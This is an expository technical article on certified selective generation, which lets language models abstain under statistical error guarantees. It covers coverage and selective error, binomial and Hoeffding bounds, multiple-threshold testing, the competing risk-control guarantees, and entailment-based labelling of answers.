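# Certified selective generation: trading off abstention and error guarantees in language models

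## Abstaining systems and what an error certificate promises

A selective generator is a language model with a rule that decides whether to return each answer the model generates or to abstain, usually with the words "I don't know". Developers build such systems because language models produce fluent but false answers, and in some uses a false answer does more harm than no answer. A certified selective generator adds an upper limit on the share of returned answers that are wrong. The developer computes this limit from a sample of labelled answers, and it holds with a stated probability. Most of the vocabulary comes from older work on classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline to classify an input.

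A question from the experiments of Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, illustrates the steps. They asked Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, "Who is the actor who plays Draco Malfoy?" The model built its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, always appending the most probable token, and produced "The actor who plays Draco Malfoy is Tom Felton." The answer is correct, but a deployed system has no reference answer to check against, though it can compute a score.

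A scoring model is any function that gives a generated answer a confidence score. The obvious choice is the probability of the answer under the language model itself, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

s(x, ŷ) = p(ŷ₁ | x) × p(ŷ₂ | x, ŷ₁) × p(ŷ₃ | x, ŷ₁, ŷ₂) × …

where x is the question and ŷ₁, ŷ₂, … are the tokens of the answer. Lee and colleagues also used a self-consistency score. For that one, the system asks the same question several more times with different random seeds, and a second model rates how far each new answer supports the original. The score is the average rating. If the new answers all name Felton it will be close to 1, and if they name several different actors it will be low.

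A selection rule then compares the score with a threshold τ. If τ is 0.70, the system returns an answer that scores 0.81 but replaces one that scores 0.52 with "I don't know". A rule may also combine several scoring models and return the answer only if every score clears its own threshold. In the experiment, the certified system returned the Felton answer, while a baseline system withheld it. Lee and colleagues had calibrated the baseline on labels that counted an answer as correct only when it matched the reference answer word for word. Such labels mark many right answers as wrong (the reference for this question began "Thomas Andrew Felton"), which made the baseline's selection rule overly cautious.

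Here the system decides whether to abstain after the model has finished its answer, as is usual in certified work. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) describes systems that decide earlier, after seeing only the question, and proposes one that can stop partway through a chain of reasoning if the estimated chance of success falls too low.

### Coverage and selective error rate

Two numbers describe how a selective generator behaves. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and the selective error rate is the share of returned answers that are wrong:

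coverage = P(answered)

selective error rate = P(wrong | answered) = P(wrong and answered) / P(answered)

The table below gives ten invented answers, sorted by score, with a threshold of 0.70.

| Answer | Score | Right or wrong | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | returned |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | returned |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | returned |
| 4 | 0.86 | right | returned |
| 5 | 0.81 | right | returned |
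| 6 | 0.74 | right | returned |
| 7 | 0.66 | wrong | "I don't know" |
| 8 | 0.52 | right | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 0.41 | wrong | "I don't know" |
| 10 | 0.23 | wrong | "I don't know" |

The system returns six of its ten answers, so coverage is 60%. One of the six is wrong, which makes the selective error rate 1/6, or about 17%. Without abstention, the error rate would have been 40%. Wrong answers reach the user on only 10% of all questions, but a user who has just received an answer should care about the 17%, the error rate among returned answers. The rule also withheld one correct answer, answer 8.

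Raising the threshold can increase the selective error rate. At 0.90 the system returns three answers, one of them wrong, so the rate rises to 33%. A wrong answer given with high confidence makes up a larger share of the returned answers as the system returns fewer of them.

These are rates on a sample of ten. The rates that matter are those over all the questions the system might receive. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that both rates are unknown, because they depend on a distribution that nobody observes directly.

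### Why a confidence score is not a guarantee

If a score is perfectly calibrated, exactly a fraction t of the answers with score t are right. A threshold of 0.70 then keeps the error rate among returned answers to at most 30%, because each has at least a 70% chance of being right. Without perfect calibration, a score of 0.70 need not mean a 70% chance of being right, and the threshold does not guarantee that error rate.

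Language-model scores do not generally have this property. The token-probability score falls as answers get longer, because each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. A generative model also spreads its probability over many possible completions, as *Trust but Verify* (2026) mentions, so a model that is quite sure about Tom Felton may still give each particular sentence naming him a low probability. Overconfidence is worse for a selective system. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) notes that models sometimes produce unsupported answers with high confidence, and these answers pass the threshold.

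For selection, a score mainly needs to rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) assume only that scores give a ranking, and they merely hope that the ranking is good. But a ranking alone doesn't determine the error rate at a given threshold. If every score in the table is squared, the ten answers stay in the same order, yet the threshold of 0.70 returns four answers instead of six, with one wrong, for an error rate of 25%. Even if every right answer outscored every wrong one, all ten scores could be above 0.70, and the rule would then return every answer, including the four wrong ones.

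Ranking quality still strongly affects how much a system can answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same kind of image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first score was the network's largest output probability, and the second was how much the output varied over repeated runs with random units switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. They could detect this difference only by counting errors on labelled images, not from the scores alone.

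Counting errors on a labelled sample is the right idea, but the raw count can mislead. If the true selective error rate of the rule in the table were 40%, the chance of seeing at most one wrong answer among six returned would be 0.6⁶ + 6 × 0.4 × 0.6⁵, or about 23%, so a poor rule can look as good as this one by chance. This becomes more likely when a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best count.

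A benchmark result for an abstaining system also does not guarantee a limit on its error rate for future questions. In one test by Davidov and colleagues, a model solved 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When it abstained on 90% of them, it answered 64% of the rest correctly, which is a selective error rate of 36% at 10% coverage. This measurement is useful and shows a large improvement, but their theorems compare expected rewards and do not provide such a limit.

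### The certificate

An error certificate supplies such a limit. The user chooses an error target α, the highest selective error rate they will accept, and a failure budget δ, the probability with which they will tolerate a false certificate. The developer collects a calibration set: questions with generated answers, each labelled right or wrong, which played no part in training the model. From this set the procedure computes a certified error bound Û for a candidate rule and passes the rule if Û is at or below α. For a rule that passes, the claim is

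P(wrong | answered) ≤ α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set.

There are two probabilities in this statement, and they refer to different things.

The inner probability, P(wrong | answered), is the long-run share of wrong answers among those a fixed rule would return on future questions. With α = 0.25, the default setting of Lee and colleagues, the claim is that this share is at most a quarter. A particular batch of 100 returned answers could still contain 28 wrong ones by chance.

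The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. Lee and colleagues set δ to 0.02. If a thousand teams with the same model each drew their own calibration set from the same source and ran the same procedure, on average no more than 20 would deploy a rule whose true selective error rate exceeds 25%. Those teams would have drawn samples on which the rule made unusually few errors, and they could not tell this from the calibration set. For any single team the certificate is either true or false. δ limits how often the procedure produces false certificates, but not how far the true rate exceeds 25% when a certificate is false, so that rate could be 26% or 60%.

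Dong and Shinnou's theorem covers the case where no rule passes. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the target. Suppose the scoring model is so poor that no available threshold truly meets α. Then every certificate the procedure issues is false, but the guarantee still holds because at most 2% of teams receive one. So δ is not the probability that a certificate is false given that a team has received one. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn that their guarantee also gives no "confidence conditional on passing".

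The main guarantee of Wang and colleagues is weaker than the certificate above, though the two are easy to confuse. It controls the error rate on average over both calibration sets and future questions. If half of all calibration sets led to rules with a 5% error rate and the other half to rules with 15%, at equal coverage, the average would meet a target of 10%, but half the teams would be running a system with a 15% error rate. A certificate with δ = 0.02 rules this out. For someone who will calibrate once and then deploy, the high-probability guarantee seems clearly more useful, though it generally requires more labels or more abstention.

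Neither version applies to a particular answer, so the person who asked about Draco Malfoy should not be told that the reply has at least a 75% chance of being right. An answer that scored 0.98 has the same certificate as one that barely cleared the threshold, though their error rates probably differ. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, emphasise that the guarantee doesn't apply to a particular kind of question either. If 90% of returned answers concern easy topics with a 5% error rate and the rest concern hard topics with a 55% error rate, the overall rate is exactly 10%, but a user who asks only about the hard topics gets more wrong answers than right ones.

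Nor does an error certificate guarantee any coverage. A system could meet a strict target while answering one question in a hundred.

Finally, the certificate depends on where the questions come from. The standard assumption is that the calibration examples and the future ones are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that they come from the same source in the same proportions, so calibrating on trivia questions gives no certificate for tax questions. "Independent" means that one example carries no information about the next, so a hundred rewordings of one question do not count as a hundred examples. The language model also has to stay the same, because the labels describe one model's answers and a new version will get different questions wrong. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem under exchangeability, a weaker condition which requires only that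 the order of the examples carry no information. Their proof treats the examples as i.i.d., however, so it seems safer to assume that the theorem requires this. Real deployments may not satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, which Lee and colleagues list among the limitations of their own method.

### From the reject option to generated text

C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 treated the reject option, or abstention, as a problem of minimizing expected loss. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the optimal rule is to answer when p is at least 1 − c and abstain otherwise. This rule requires the true value of p. As El-Yaniv and Wiener note, Chow worked with distributions that are fully known.

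El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that requirement in 2010 and asked what a learner can achieve from a finite sample. They defined coverage and selective error rate (which they call risk) as above and studied the trade-off between them, assuming that some classifier in a known family makes no errors. One of their strategies keeps every classifier in the family that fits the sample and answers only where all of them agree. It never errs, because the perfect classifier is among those it keeps. If the family is finite, the strategy rejects a share of inputs that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sample size. For linear classifiers, an infinite family, they constructed a case in which any learner that guarantees zero error must reject every input.

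Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the high-probability certificate to deep neural networks in 2017. They preferred an error target to Chow's costs because many applications have costs that are hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot disengaging itself. Their method takes a trained network as given and searches for a threshold whose error bound meets the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it classified every image. With a target of 1%, a failure budget of 0.001 and about 5,000 labelled images for calibration, the selective version classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

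*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "selective generation" for a system that withholds summaries and translations it judges to be of low quality. Lee and colleagues then extended Geifman and El-Yaniv's certificate to free-text question answering. The fully labelled version of their method needed little change to the statistics. Deciding what counts as correct was harder, because a question can have many correct free-text answers, while a photograph in CIFAR-10 has only one correct class.

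## Certifying one scoring model and one threshold

The simplest case to certify is a system with one scoring model and one threshold, say 0.70, both fixed by the developer before seeing any labels. Suppose the calibration set holds 500 answers, of which 200 score above 0.70, and 10 of those 200 are wrong. The observed selective error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher, and the certificate depends on how much higher it could be.

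### The binomial bound

Each calibration answer is rejected, accepted and right, or accepted and wrong. If the examples are i.i.d., the 300 rejected answers carry no information about the error rate among accepted ones. If the threshold accepts n answers, the number of wrong ones, k, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability R, the true selective error rate. With n = 200, k has the same distribution as the number of heads in 200 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. Dong and Shinnou prove explicitly that k is binomial given n.

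The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, inverts this distribution. For any candidate error rate r, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors is

P(Bin(n, r) ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. This probability falls as r rises. With n = 200 and k = 10 it is about 58% at r = 5% and 0.8% at r = 10%. The certified error bound Û is the value of r at which it equals δ. For δ = 0.05 that is 8.3%, so the rule passes an error target of 10%.

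Û is lower than the true rate R only if the sample contained so few errors that a count that low or lower had a probability below δ. This happens in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Most statistical software can compute Û in one call as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound from the same counts:

Û = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

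The Hoeffding bound here is 5% + 8.7% = 13.7%, so the rule fails the 10% target. The added margin depends only on n, so it must be large enough for error rates near 50%, where counts vary most, even though counts vary much less near 5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for this difference and is never above the Hoeffding bound.

The difference matters most at strict targets. If no accepted answer is wrong, the binomial probability reduces to (1 − r)ⁿ, so the rule passes when

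(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, that is, n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the developer needs at least 29 accepted answers, all correct. With 28, a rule with a 10% error rate would get every answer right 5.2% of the time, which exceeds δ. One wrong answer raises the requirement to 46 accepted answers, two raise it to 61, and three to 76. With no errors, the Hoeffding bound requires 150 accepted answers. At α = 0.05, again with no errors, Clopper–Pearson requires 59 and Hoeffding requires 600.

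Dong and Shinnou compared the two bounds on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, using seven language models and 100 random splits into calibration and test halves. At a 5% target, no threshold passed with the Hoeffding bound in any split for six of the seven models. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, a threshold passed in every split for four models and in 96 splits for a fifth. At a 10% target, both bounds gave a passing threshold in every split for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, coverage was then 74% with Hoeffding and 83% with Clopper–Pearson. There seems to be little reason to use the Hoeffding bound when each answer is either right or wrong, since the exact Clopper–Pearson calculation also takes little compute.

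### Why trying many thresholds spends the failure budget

All of this assumes the threshold is fixed in advance. In practice, the developer wants the loosest threshold that passes and has to search for it.

Imagine a scoring model that carries no information, attached to a language model whose error rate is a hair above 10%. Every threshold then has that same error rate, so every certificate at α = 0.10 is false. A developer who tests only the threshold that accepts 29 answers gets a false certificate with probability 4.7%, which is within the budget of δ = 0.05. If that threshold fails and the developer goes on to the one that accepts 46, which passes with at most one error, the total rises to 7.2%. Adding the threshold that accepts 61 answers brings it to 9.0%, and the one that accepts 76 brings it to 10.3%. No single test has more than a 5% chance of a false pass, but the search as a whole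 has twice that. (The thresholds in between add nothing, because a rule that passes at 50 accepted answers with one error would already have passed at 46.)

The simplest remedy is a union bound. The probability that at least one of K tests gives a false pass is at most the sum of their individual false-pass probabilities, so the developer lists K thresholds in advance and tests each one with a false-pass probability of at most δ/K. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K bounds hold, so the developer may pick any threshold that passes.

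Fixed-order testing, a procedure in *Learn Then Test*, avoids dividing the error budget δ among the thresholds. *Learn Then Test* is a framework by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues for turning statistical tests into risk guarantees. The developer puts the thresholds in an order that does not depend on the labels, usually from strict to loose, and tests each with the full budget δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the developer uses the last threshold that passed. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. Because that is a single fixed threshold, the chance of this is at most δ, however many thresholds follow it.

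Under the stopping rule, a very strict first threshold ends the procedure immediately because it accepts too few answers to pass. The developer therefore has to start at a threshold that is likely to accept enough answers, which a separate pilot sample can suggest. An early failure due to chance also rules out every looser threshold after it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search that starts in the middle of the sorted calibration scores. If the bound there meets the target, the search moves halfway towards looser thresholds, and if not, halfway towards stricter ones. With N calibration answers this takes ⌈log₂ N⌉ steps, and the bound at each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/⌈log₂ N⌉. Their experiment with about 5,000 labelled images took 13 steps.

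The table shows what each approach requires when α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and no accepted answer is wrong.

| Procedure | Budget per threshold | Accepted answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold fixed in advance | 0.05 | 29 |
| Fixed-order testing | 0.05 | 29 |
| Binary search over 1,000 thresholds | 0.005 | 51 |
| Union bound over 20 thresholds | 0.0025 | 57 |
| Union bound over 1,000 thresholds | 0.00005 | 94 |

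The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. Testing more thresholds also raises the error bound by a smaller proportion when there is more data. With 2,000 accepted answers, 160 of them wrong, dividing the allowed failure probability by 1,000 raises the Clopper–Pearson bound from about 9% to between 10% and 11%.

### Whether the logarithmic correction is enough

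Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the binomial bound at each step of a binary search and add up the failure probabilities over the steps. But the bound holds for a threshold that doesn't depend on the labels, and after the first step, whether the search moves up or down depends on how many errors it found. By the fourth step it could be at any of eight thresholds. A run visits only ⌈log₂ N⌉ thresholds, but it could reach any of the N, so a union bound over all the thresholds it might visit would require a failure probability of δ/N for each.

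The smaller correction does hold if the true selective error rate never falls as the threshold loosens. The proof fixes a list of thresholds in advance and compares the real search with a reference search that uses the true error rates, moving looser whenever a threshold meets the target and stricter whenever it doesn't. The reference search uses no data, so it visits a fixed set of at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ thresholds. The real search follows the same path until it either passes a threshold that misses the target (a false pass) or fails one that meets it. After failing one that meets the target, it visits only stricter thresholds, which also meet the target, so no false pass can follow. The first false pass, if there is one, must therefore happen at a threshold that the reference search visits. Each of these has a false-pass probability of at most δ/⌈log₂ N⌉, so the probability of any false pass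 is at most δ.

The argument fails if the error rate can fall as the threshold loosens, because a threshold stricter than a good one may then be bad. The confident mistakes described earlier can cause this. The search may still stay within its budget, since exceeding it would require false passes to coincide with the particular turns that lead to the bad thresholds. If the turns and the false passes were unrelated, the logarithmic correction would still be enough. The correction is therefore proven only for a well-ordered score. A developer who doesn't want to rely on the ordering can use the union bound, though the system will then accept moderately fewer answers.

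A smaller issue is that Geifman and El-Yaniv place their thresholds at calibration scores, which are themselves random. This does little harm for a single threshold. If the threshold is the 201st highest score, for example, the 200 answers above it are still independent draws from the region above it, and the binomial count is correct as long as the developer leaves out the answer at the threshold.

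### Taking the loosest threshold that passes

The implementations of two methods from 2026 do not correct for testing multiple thresholds. They compute the bound at level δ for every candidate threshold and keep the loosest one that passes.

In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) count errors at a threshold, compute an upper bound on the error rate, and then select the threshold to use. The upper bound is sound because it concerns a fixed threshold. They select the loosest threshold for which the bound is at most α both there and at every stricter threshold. They argue that no correction for multiple tests is needed, because the true error rate typically doesn't fall as the threshold loosens.

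Taken literally, this definition is a form of fixed-order testing that would never return a threshold. The strictest threshold accepts one answer, and even if that answer is correct, the Clopper–Pearson bound at δ = 0.05 is 95%. For practical use, Wang, Duan and colleagues describe a procedure that drops the condition on stricter thresholds and takes the loosest threshold whose own bound meets α. The guarantee for a fixed threshold doesn't carry over to this choice, even if the true error rate never falls as the threshold loosens. The uninformative score in the example meets that condition because its true error rate is constant, yet the scan still issues false certificates more than 10% of the time with a budget of 5%.

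Dong and Shinnou's method, CIC, has a similar gap between theorem and algorithm, though they are more open about it. Their theorem tests a grid of K thresholds fixed in advance, each at level δ/K, and the union-bound proof is correct. Their printed algorithm instead tests at level δ at every calibration score. They call this fixed-sequence testing (another name for fixed-order testing) and justify it by the near-monotonic error rate. But the proof of fixed-order testing requires stopping at the first failure, and their algorithm continues, overwriting its choice whenever a later threshold passes. They do note that their exact guarantee is cleanest for a prespecified grid, or with an extra data split or correction.

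It is harder to tell how much this matters in practice, but the published results look fairly good. With the Clopper–Pearson bound and a 10% target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the average test error for Dong and Shinnou's seven models was between 7.1% and 9.2%. Coverage depended heavily on the model, at 86.5% for Qwen2.5-14B but 13.2% for Vicuna-13B, an older model that got 35% of all questions wrong. On real data the error rate tends to rise as the threshold loosens, so only a few thresholds have error rates close enough to the target to produce a false pass. The inflation is therefore probably smaller than in the uninformative case.

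The tables give means and standard deviations but not the number of splits that exceeded the target, so they don't test the guarantee. Two entries at the 5% target have mean errors above it. With Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA, 86 of the 100 splits had no passing threshold, and the other 14 had a mean test error of 5.5%. With Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, only one split passed, with an error of 5.7%. When a system can rarely meet the target, the splits that pass often do so by chance. These results don't contradict the theorem, which permits a few false certificates among 100 splits.

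The *COIN* results give an indirect count of the trials in which test error exceeded the target. Wang, Duan and colleagues measured "power", the share of the model's correct answers that the system returns. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA at a 25% target, power was 0.92 with the Hoeffding bound and 0.79 with Clopper–Pearson, and they present this as a gain from the Hoeffding version. But the Clopper–Pearson bound is never higher than the Hoeffding bound, so on the same calibration set it must select a threshold at least as loose and return at least as many correct answers. The reversal comes from the scoring, which counted any trial whose test error exceeded the target as zero power. For the average to drop by 0.13 in this way, the Clopper–Pearson version must have exceeded the target in at least 13 of the 100 trials, assuming that both versions used the same splits. The failure budget was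 0.05, but 13% isn't an estimate of the false-certificate rate, because the error on a finite test set can exceed 25% when the true rate does not. It would still be useful to see the same experiment with a union bound over a fixed grid.

Wang, Ye and colleagues provide something close to that. As a comparison for their own method, they ran an exact binomial test on 20 thresholds chosen on separate data, testing each at level δ/20. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B, a 10% error target and 2,738 calibration labels, this corrected procedure answered 76.8% of questions with an error rate of about 7.6%. An uncorrected rule, which only required the observed error rate to be slightly below the target, answered 84.6% with an error rate of 9.9%. Certification therefore reduced coverage by about eight percentage points, which includes the effects of both the whole margin for sampling error and the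 correction for 20 thresholds.

### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

Papers on selective generation often use "false discovery rate" or "risk control" for different quantities. *COIN*, for example, uses "FDR" for the selective error rate of a fixed rule. At least four guarantees are in use:

- High-probability selective error: with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the deployed rule has a selective error rate of at most α. This is the error certificate.
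- Expected selective error: the expected number of wrong answers returned, divided by the expected number of answers returned, is at most α. Both expectations average over calibration sets as well as future questions.
- FDR over a batch: for a batch of future questions, the share of returned answers that are wrong is at most α on average. A batch with no returned answers counts as zero.
- Wrong answers among all questions: the probability that a new question receives a wrong answer is at most α. Abstentions count in the denominator.

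Suppose a procedure has a target error rate of 10%. Half of all calibration sets lead it to choose rule A, which answers 60% of questions with a 5% error rate. The other half lead it to choose rule B, which answers 20% with a 25% error rate.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the deployed rule exceeds 10% | chance of rule B | 50% |
| Expected selective error | (0.5 × 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20) | 10% |
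| FDR over a batch of ten questions | 0.5 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) + 0.5 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) | 13.7% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25 | 4% |

The procedure meets the target for expected selective error and for wrong answers among all questions. It misses the target for batch FDR and falls far short of an error certificate with δ = 0.05. Rule B raises the expected selective error less than the batch FDR because it returns few answers and so has little weight in the ratio. The batch FDR also depends on batch size. It is 4% for a single question, the same as the rate of wrong answers among all questions, and approaches 15%, the unweighted average of 5% and 25%, as the batch grows.

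An error certificate at level α does not guarantee that the expected selective error is at most α. If 95% of calibration sets led to a 10% error rate and 5% led to a 60% error rate, at equal coverage, the certificate would be valid for α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, but the expected selective error would be 12.5%.

Wang, Ye and colleagues aim to control the expected selective error. They build on an earlier method, Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), which is the uncorrected rule in the comparison above. LEC replaces the ratio with a loss, to which each returned wrong answer adds 1 − α and from which each returned right answer subtracts α. The expected selective error is at most α exactly when the expected loss on a new question is at most zero. LEC chooses the loosest threshold at which the total loss on the calibration set is at most −1.

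This total can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, and choosing the loosest threshold with a favourable total introduces the same kind of bias as scanning for a passing bound. Wang, Ye and colleagues demonstrate this with an example in which uncertainty is uniform between 0 and 1, and answers are right below 0.10, wrong from 0.10 to 0.20, right from 0.20 to 0.60 and wrong above that. With 25 calibration answers and a 20% target, LEC's expected selective error is 20.8%. The excess is small, but it comes from complete enumeration rather than simulation, so it disproves the general claim. The example does not directly apply to COIN or CIC, which use confidence bounds.

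Their replacement, SC-LEC, limits how far the search can go. One part of the labelled data certifies an "anchor", a strict threshold whose expected loss is at most −η for some positive margin η. The search then uses N fresh calibration answers and looks at no more than h scores beyond the anchor. A new question falls into that window with probability at most h/(N + 1). Even if every answer there were wrong, the expected loss would rise by at most (1 − α)h/(N + 1). The developer chooses h so that the margin covers this:

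(1 − α)h / (N + 1) ≤ η(1 − q)

where q is an upper limit on the chance that the anchor itself looks infeasible on the fresh data. In one run with α = 0.20, N = 2,738 and a margin of about 0.081, this allowed a window of 275 scores, roughly a tenth of the calibration set. (Another version of the method, based on how much the threshold moves when one example is removed, allowed 190.) Because η comes from data, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the data that certify the anchor, and it still averages over the final calibration.

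Although this guarantee is weaker than an error certificate, it usually permitted fewer answers in the experiments. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 10% target, SC-LEC answered 58.0% of questions with a 3.6% error rate. The corrected binomial test, given the same total number of labels, answered 79.3% with an 8.1% error rate. Over 60 combinations of dataset, model and target, the binomial test had higher coverage in 51, equal coverage in three and lower coverage in six. Part of the gap arises because the main version of SC-LEC picks the anchor with the largest margin rather than the one with the most coverage. Wang, Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the binomial test may be preferable for a fixed deployment, and on these results it looks like the better default.

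Wang, Duan and colleagues mainly compared COIN with conformal alignment, which controls batch FDR. On CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, COIN had a power of 0.85, which was 0.36 higher than conformal alignment's. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods provide different guarantees, and because the scoring gave zero power to any trial whose error share exceeded the target. A method that controls the average error share, as conformal alignment does, is allowed to exceed the target in some trials.

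Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, limit the fraction of all questions that receive a wrong answer. Their system generates one answer per problem and scores it by the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. To set the cutoff, they compute j = ⌊(N + 1)α⌋, sort the wrong calibration answers from most to least confident, and return only answers more confident than the j-th wrong one. With 300 calibration problems and α = 0.065, j is 19, so at most 18 wrong calibration answers pass the cutoff. The proof adds the new problem to the calibration set as the 301st. Among any 301 problems, at most 19 can have wrong answers that would pass a cutoff computed from the other 300. The new problem is equally likely to be any of the 301, so the chance that the system returns a wrong answer to it is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. Searching for the cutoff requires no statistical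 correction, because loosening it can never reduce the number of wrong answers returned. The guarantee applies to the average rate over calibration sets, and 28 of Chen and Li's 36 measured test rates met their targets.

With the model Qwen3-8B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, this cutoff reduced wrong answers from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, within the 6.5% target. Correct answers fell from 29.3% to 16.7%. The system returned answers to only 22.5% of problems, and about 26% of those answers were wrong. This selective error rate is about four times the 6.5% target because the target limits wrong answers as a share of all problems, including those the system didn't answer.

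Chen and Li also tried to certify the selective error rate itself, using the exact binomial test over fixed cutoffs. They considered 18 combinations of model and token limit and four error targets from 10% to 30%. On Omni-MATH, they obtained a certificate in three of the 72 cases, all at the 30% target.

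## Deciding which generated answers count as correct

The bounds in the previous section use a count of wrong answers, so they require a way to decide which answers are wrong. If a method for labelling free text rejects some correct wordings or accepts some wrong answers, the certificate bounds the rate of answers labelled wrong, which may differ from the true error rate.

### Exact match and needless abstention

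Exact match, the word-for-word comparison that rejected the correct answer about Tom Felton, raises the error bound by counting correct paraphrases as errors. Suppose a rule returns 200 calibration answers, of which 10 are wrong, and exact match also rejects 60 correct paraphrases. The error count rises from 10 to 70, and with δ = 0.05 the Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 8.3% to about 41%. A stricter threshold may not help much, since a model can be very confident in an answer and still word it differently from the reference.

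Lee and colleagues compared exact-match labels with human judgements of meaning, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the token-probability score, an error target of 25% and 100 random splits of the data. With exact-match labels, no split gave a threshold whose bound met the target, but all 100 did with human judgements.

The rules that failed certification under exact match were good enough according to the human labels. The threshold with the lowest exact-match bound had a human-labeled error rate of 13.4% at 55% coverage with the token-probability score, and 9.1% at 53% coverage with self-consistency. With human labels and the self-consistency score, the same kind of search found a certified rule that answered 86.0% of questions with a 22.1% error rate.

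### Correctness as entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Lee and colleagues rewrite each reference as a full sentence and count a generated answer as right if it entails that sentence. The selective error rate becomes

P(reference does not follow from the answer | answered)

If an answer counts as correct when it entails the reference, an answer more specific than the reference passes and a vaguer one fails. But an answer that adds a false claim also passes. For example, "Tom Felton, who was born in Paris, plays Draco Malfoy" entails that Tom Felton plays Draco Malfoy, even though the birthplace is wrong. A certificate based on this test therefore limits how often answers fail to entail the reference, but not how often they contain false claims.

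Human annotators may also apply the definition loosely. Lee and colleagues present one example as correct in which the reference dates the film *Benjamin Button* to December 25, 2008. The model's answer gets the full title wrong and gives only the year, which doesn't entail the exact date. Accepting the answer is reasonable for most users, but it means that the certificate concerns the annotators' judgement, not strict entailment.

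The fully supervised method, SGen-Sup, runs Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search with a binomial bound at each step. The only change is that human entailment labels replace class labels. The laborious part is the labelling, which Lee and colleagues did by hand for 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B.

### Pseudo-labels with a bounded error

SGen-Semi, the paper's semi-supervised method, uses an entailment classifier to label some of the answers and human labels to limit the effect of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier is a language model trained to predict whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer's score is 1 minus the predicted probability that it contradicts the reference, so an answer can score highly just by not contradicting it. The method needs a threshold on this score, separate from the threshold for abstaining.

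For each candidate selection rule, the procedure works as follows:

1. Take the human-labelled answers that the rule returns. Find the lowest entailment threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the false-entailment rate, the share of returned answers that are wrong but labelled right by the judge, is at most a chosen limit F.
2. Apply this threshold to the returned answers that have no human label. Each one that scores below it gets the pseudo-label "wrong". These examples still need a reference answer, because the judge compares the two.
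3. Combine the judge's error count with bounds on its two kinds of mistake.

The search in step 1 needs no correction for trying many thresholds, since raising the entailment threshold can only remove false entailments.

Step 3 rests on an identity. Write e = 1 if an answer is right and e = 0 if it is wrong, and write ê for the judge's label. Here are invented counts for 1,000 returned answers:

| | Judge: right (ê = 1) | Judge: wrong (ê = 0) |
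|---|---|---|
| Right (e = 1) | 850 | 50 |
| Wrong (e = 0) | 30 | 70 |

There are 30 + 70 = 100 wrong answers, while the judge reports 50 + 70 = 120. The 70 answers on which both agree appear in each sum. In general, with all probabilities taken among returned answers,

P(e = 0) = P(e = 0, ê = 1) + P(e = 0, ê = 0)

P(ê = 0) = P(e = 1, ê = 0) + P(e = 0, ê = 0)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

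P(e = 0) = P(e = 0, ê = 1) − P(e = 1, ê = 0) + P(ê = 0)

error rate = false entailment − false non-entailment + pseudo-labelled error

In the example, 100 = 30 − 50 + 120. An upper bound on the error rate requires upper bounds on the added terms and a lower bound on the subtracted term.

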